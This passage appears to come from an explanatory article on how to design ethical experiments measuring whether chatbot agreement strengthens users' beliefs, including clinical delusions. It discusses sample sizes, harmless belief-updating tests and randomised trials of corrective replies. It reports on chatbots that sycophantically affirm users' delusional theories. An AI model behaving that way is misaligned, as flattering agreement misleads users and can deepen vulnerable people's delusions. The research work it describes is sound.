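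Validating the prediction takes more data than detecting an effect. If an experiment with 365 turns for each kind of reply measured exactly the predicted 0.53, its 95% interval would run from about 0.15 to 0.91, so it would confirm that there is an effect but not that the prediction was accurate. Ignoring uncertainty in the prediction, researchers would need about 1,600 turns for each kind of reply to have an 80% chance of noticing that the true effect is only half the predicted one. The published interval for the average slope implies that the prediction could be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.68, and allowing for this raises the number to more than 5,000. A chatbot company could collect that many suitable turns quickly, but a university laboratory would find it difficult.

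### What researchers can ethically test

Mehta and colleagues rule out experiments that induce delusions. The harm would be severe and foreseeable, and the participants would gain nothing. Researchers normally correct a false belief by explaining the deception afterwards, but contradicting deluded patients often fails, so the explanation might not work. Screening out vulnerable people would reduce the risk but not remove it, since a few patients in the Vanderbilt study had previously been healthy. Using simulated users avoids the harm, but Lin and colleagues argue that experiments on them are closer to observational studies than to randomised trials.

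Researchers can safely test beliefs that don't matter much to people. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to judge factual claims, such as where an Olympic Games took place, and statements of opinion. Participants set a slider between 0% and 100%, read an AI response and set the slider again. The responses varied in detail and in how confident they sounded, and on matters of opinion they were equally likely to support or oppose the participant's view. Detailed responses with medium confidence changed beliefs the most. Highly confident responses also shifted the strength of people's beliefs but reversed fewer of them.

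Wu and colleagues tested single responses, but the same beliefs would also affect a conversation. Many participants moved against the AI's advice, often because they had misread which side it supported. Researchers should therefore check how users understood each reply.

A closer harmless equivalent to the case of the man with the shop receipts would be a game in which people search for a hidden rule in a series of symbols. The series is random, but the chatbot sometimes agrees when a participant claims to have found a pattern. Researchers could measure whether participants become more convinced over many turns, and at the end show them how the computer generated the symbols.

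When users have real delusions, researchers could randomise corrective messages instead of harmful ones. A trial might compare a reply that asks what else could explain the repeated numbers with one that suggests talking to a trusted friend, provided that clinicians consider both safe and don't know which works better. Researchers could also randomly assign some users a version of the chatbot that agrees less, so that nobody receives more agreement than the product already provides. This second trial would stop being acceptable once there was good evidence that the new version was safer, because the other users would still have the less safe one.

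Micro-randomised trials already suspend randomisation when an intervention could be dangerous. Qian gives the example of an app that sends no prompts while a participant is driving. A chatbot trial could likewise suspend randomisation whenever a user mentions self-harm and send the safest known reply instead. The trial would then provide no evidence about how different replies affect users at those moments, which are among the most important.

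Results from healthy volunteers may also not apply to vulnerable users. Jiang and colleagues' participants debated for at least ten minutes, while the people in Mehta and colleagues' logs typically wrote thousands of messages and had far more at stake. An effect could even reverse. A flat contradiction might persuade a volunteer with a mild hunch but drive away someone who has built a theory around the same idea.

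Researchers can examine part of this difference in experiments. Mehta and colleagues note that delusional beliefs are fairly common in the general population, and that clinical delusions differ mainly in how preoccupied, convinced and distressed people are. A trial with harmless beliefs could measure these traits beforehand and test whether an agreeing reply has more effect on people who score higher. If the effect grew from 0.2 to 0.6 in log-odds across the range of volunteers, an effect above 0.6 would be plausible for a deluded user, but its size would be a guess. The best evidence would come from trials of safe replies that include some vulnerable users under clinical supervision, because researchers could then check the extrapolation for those replies.
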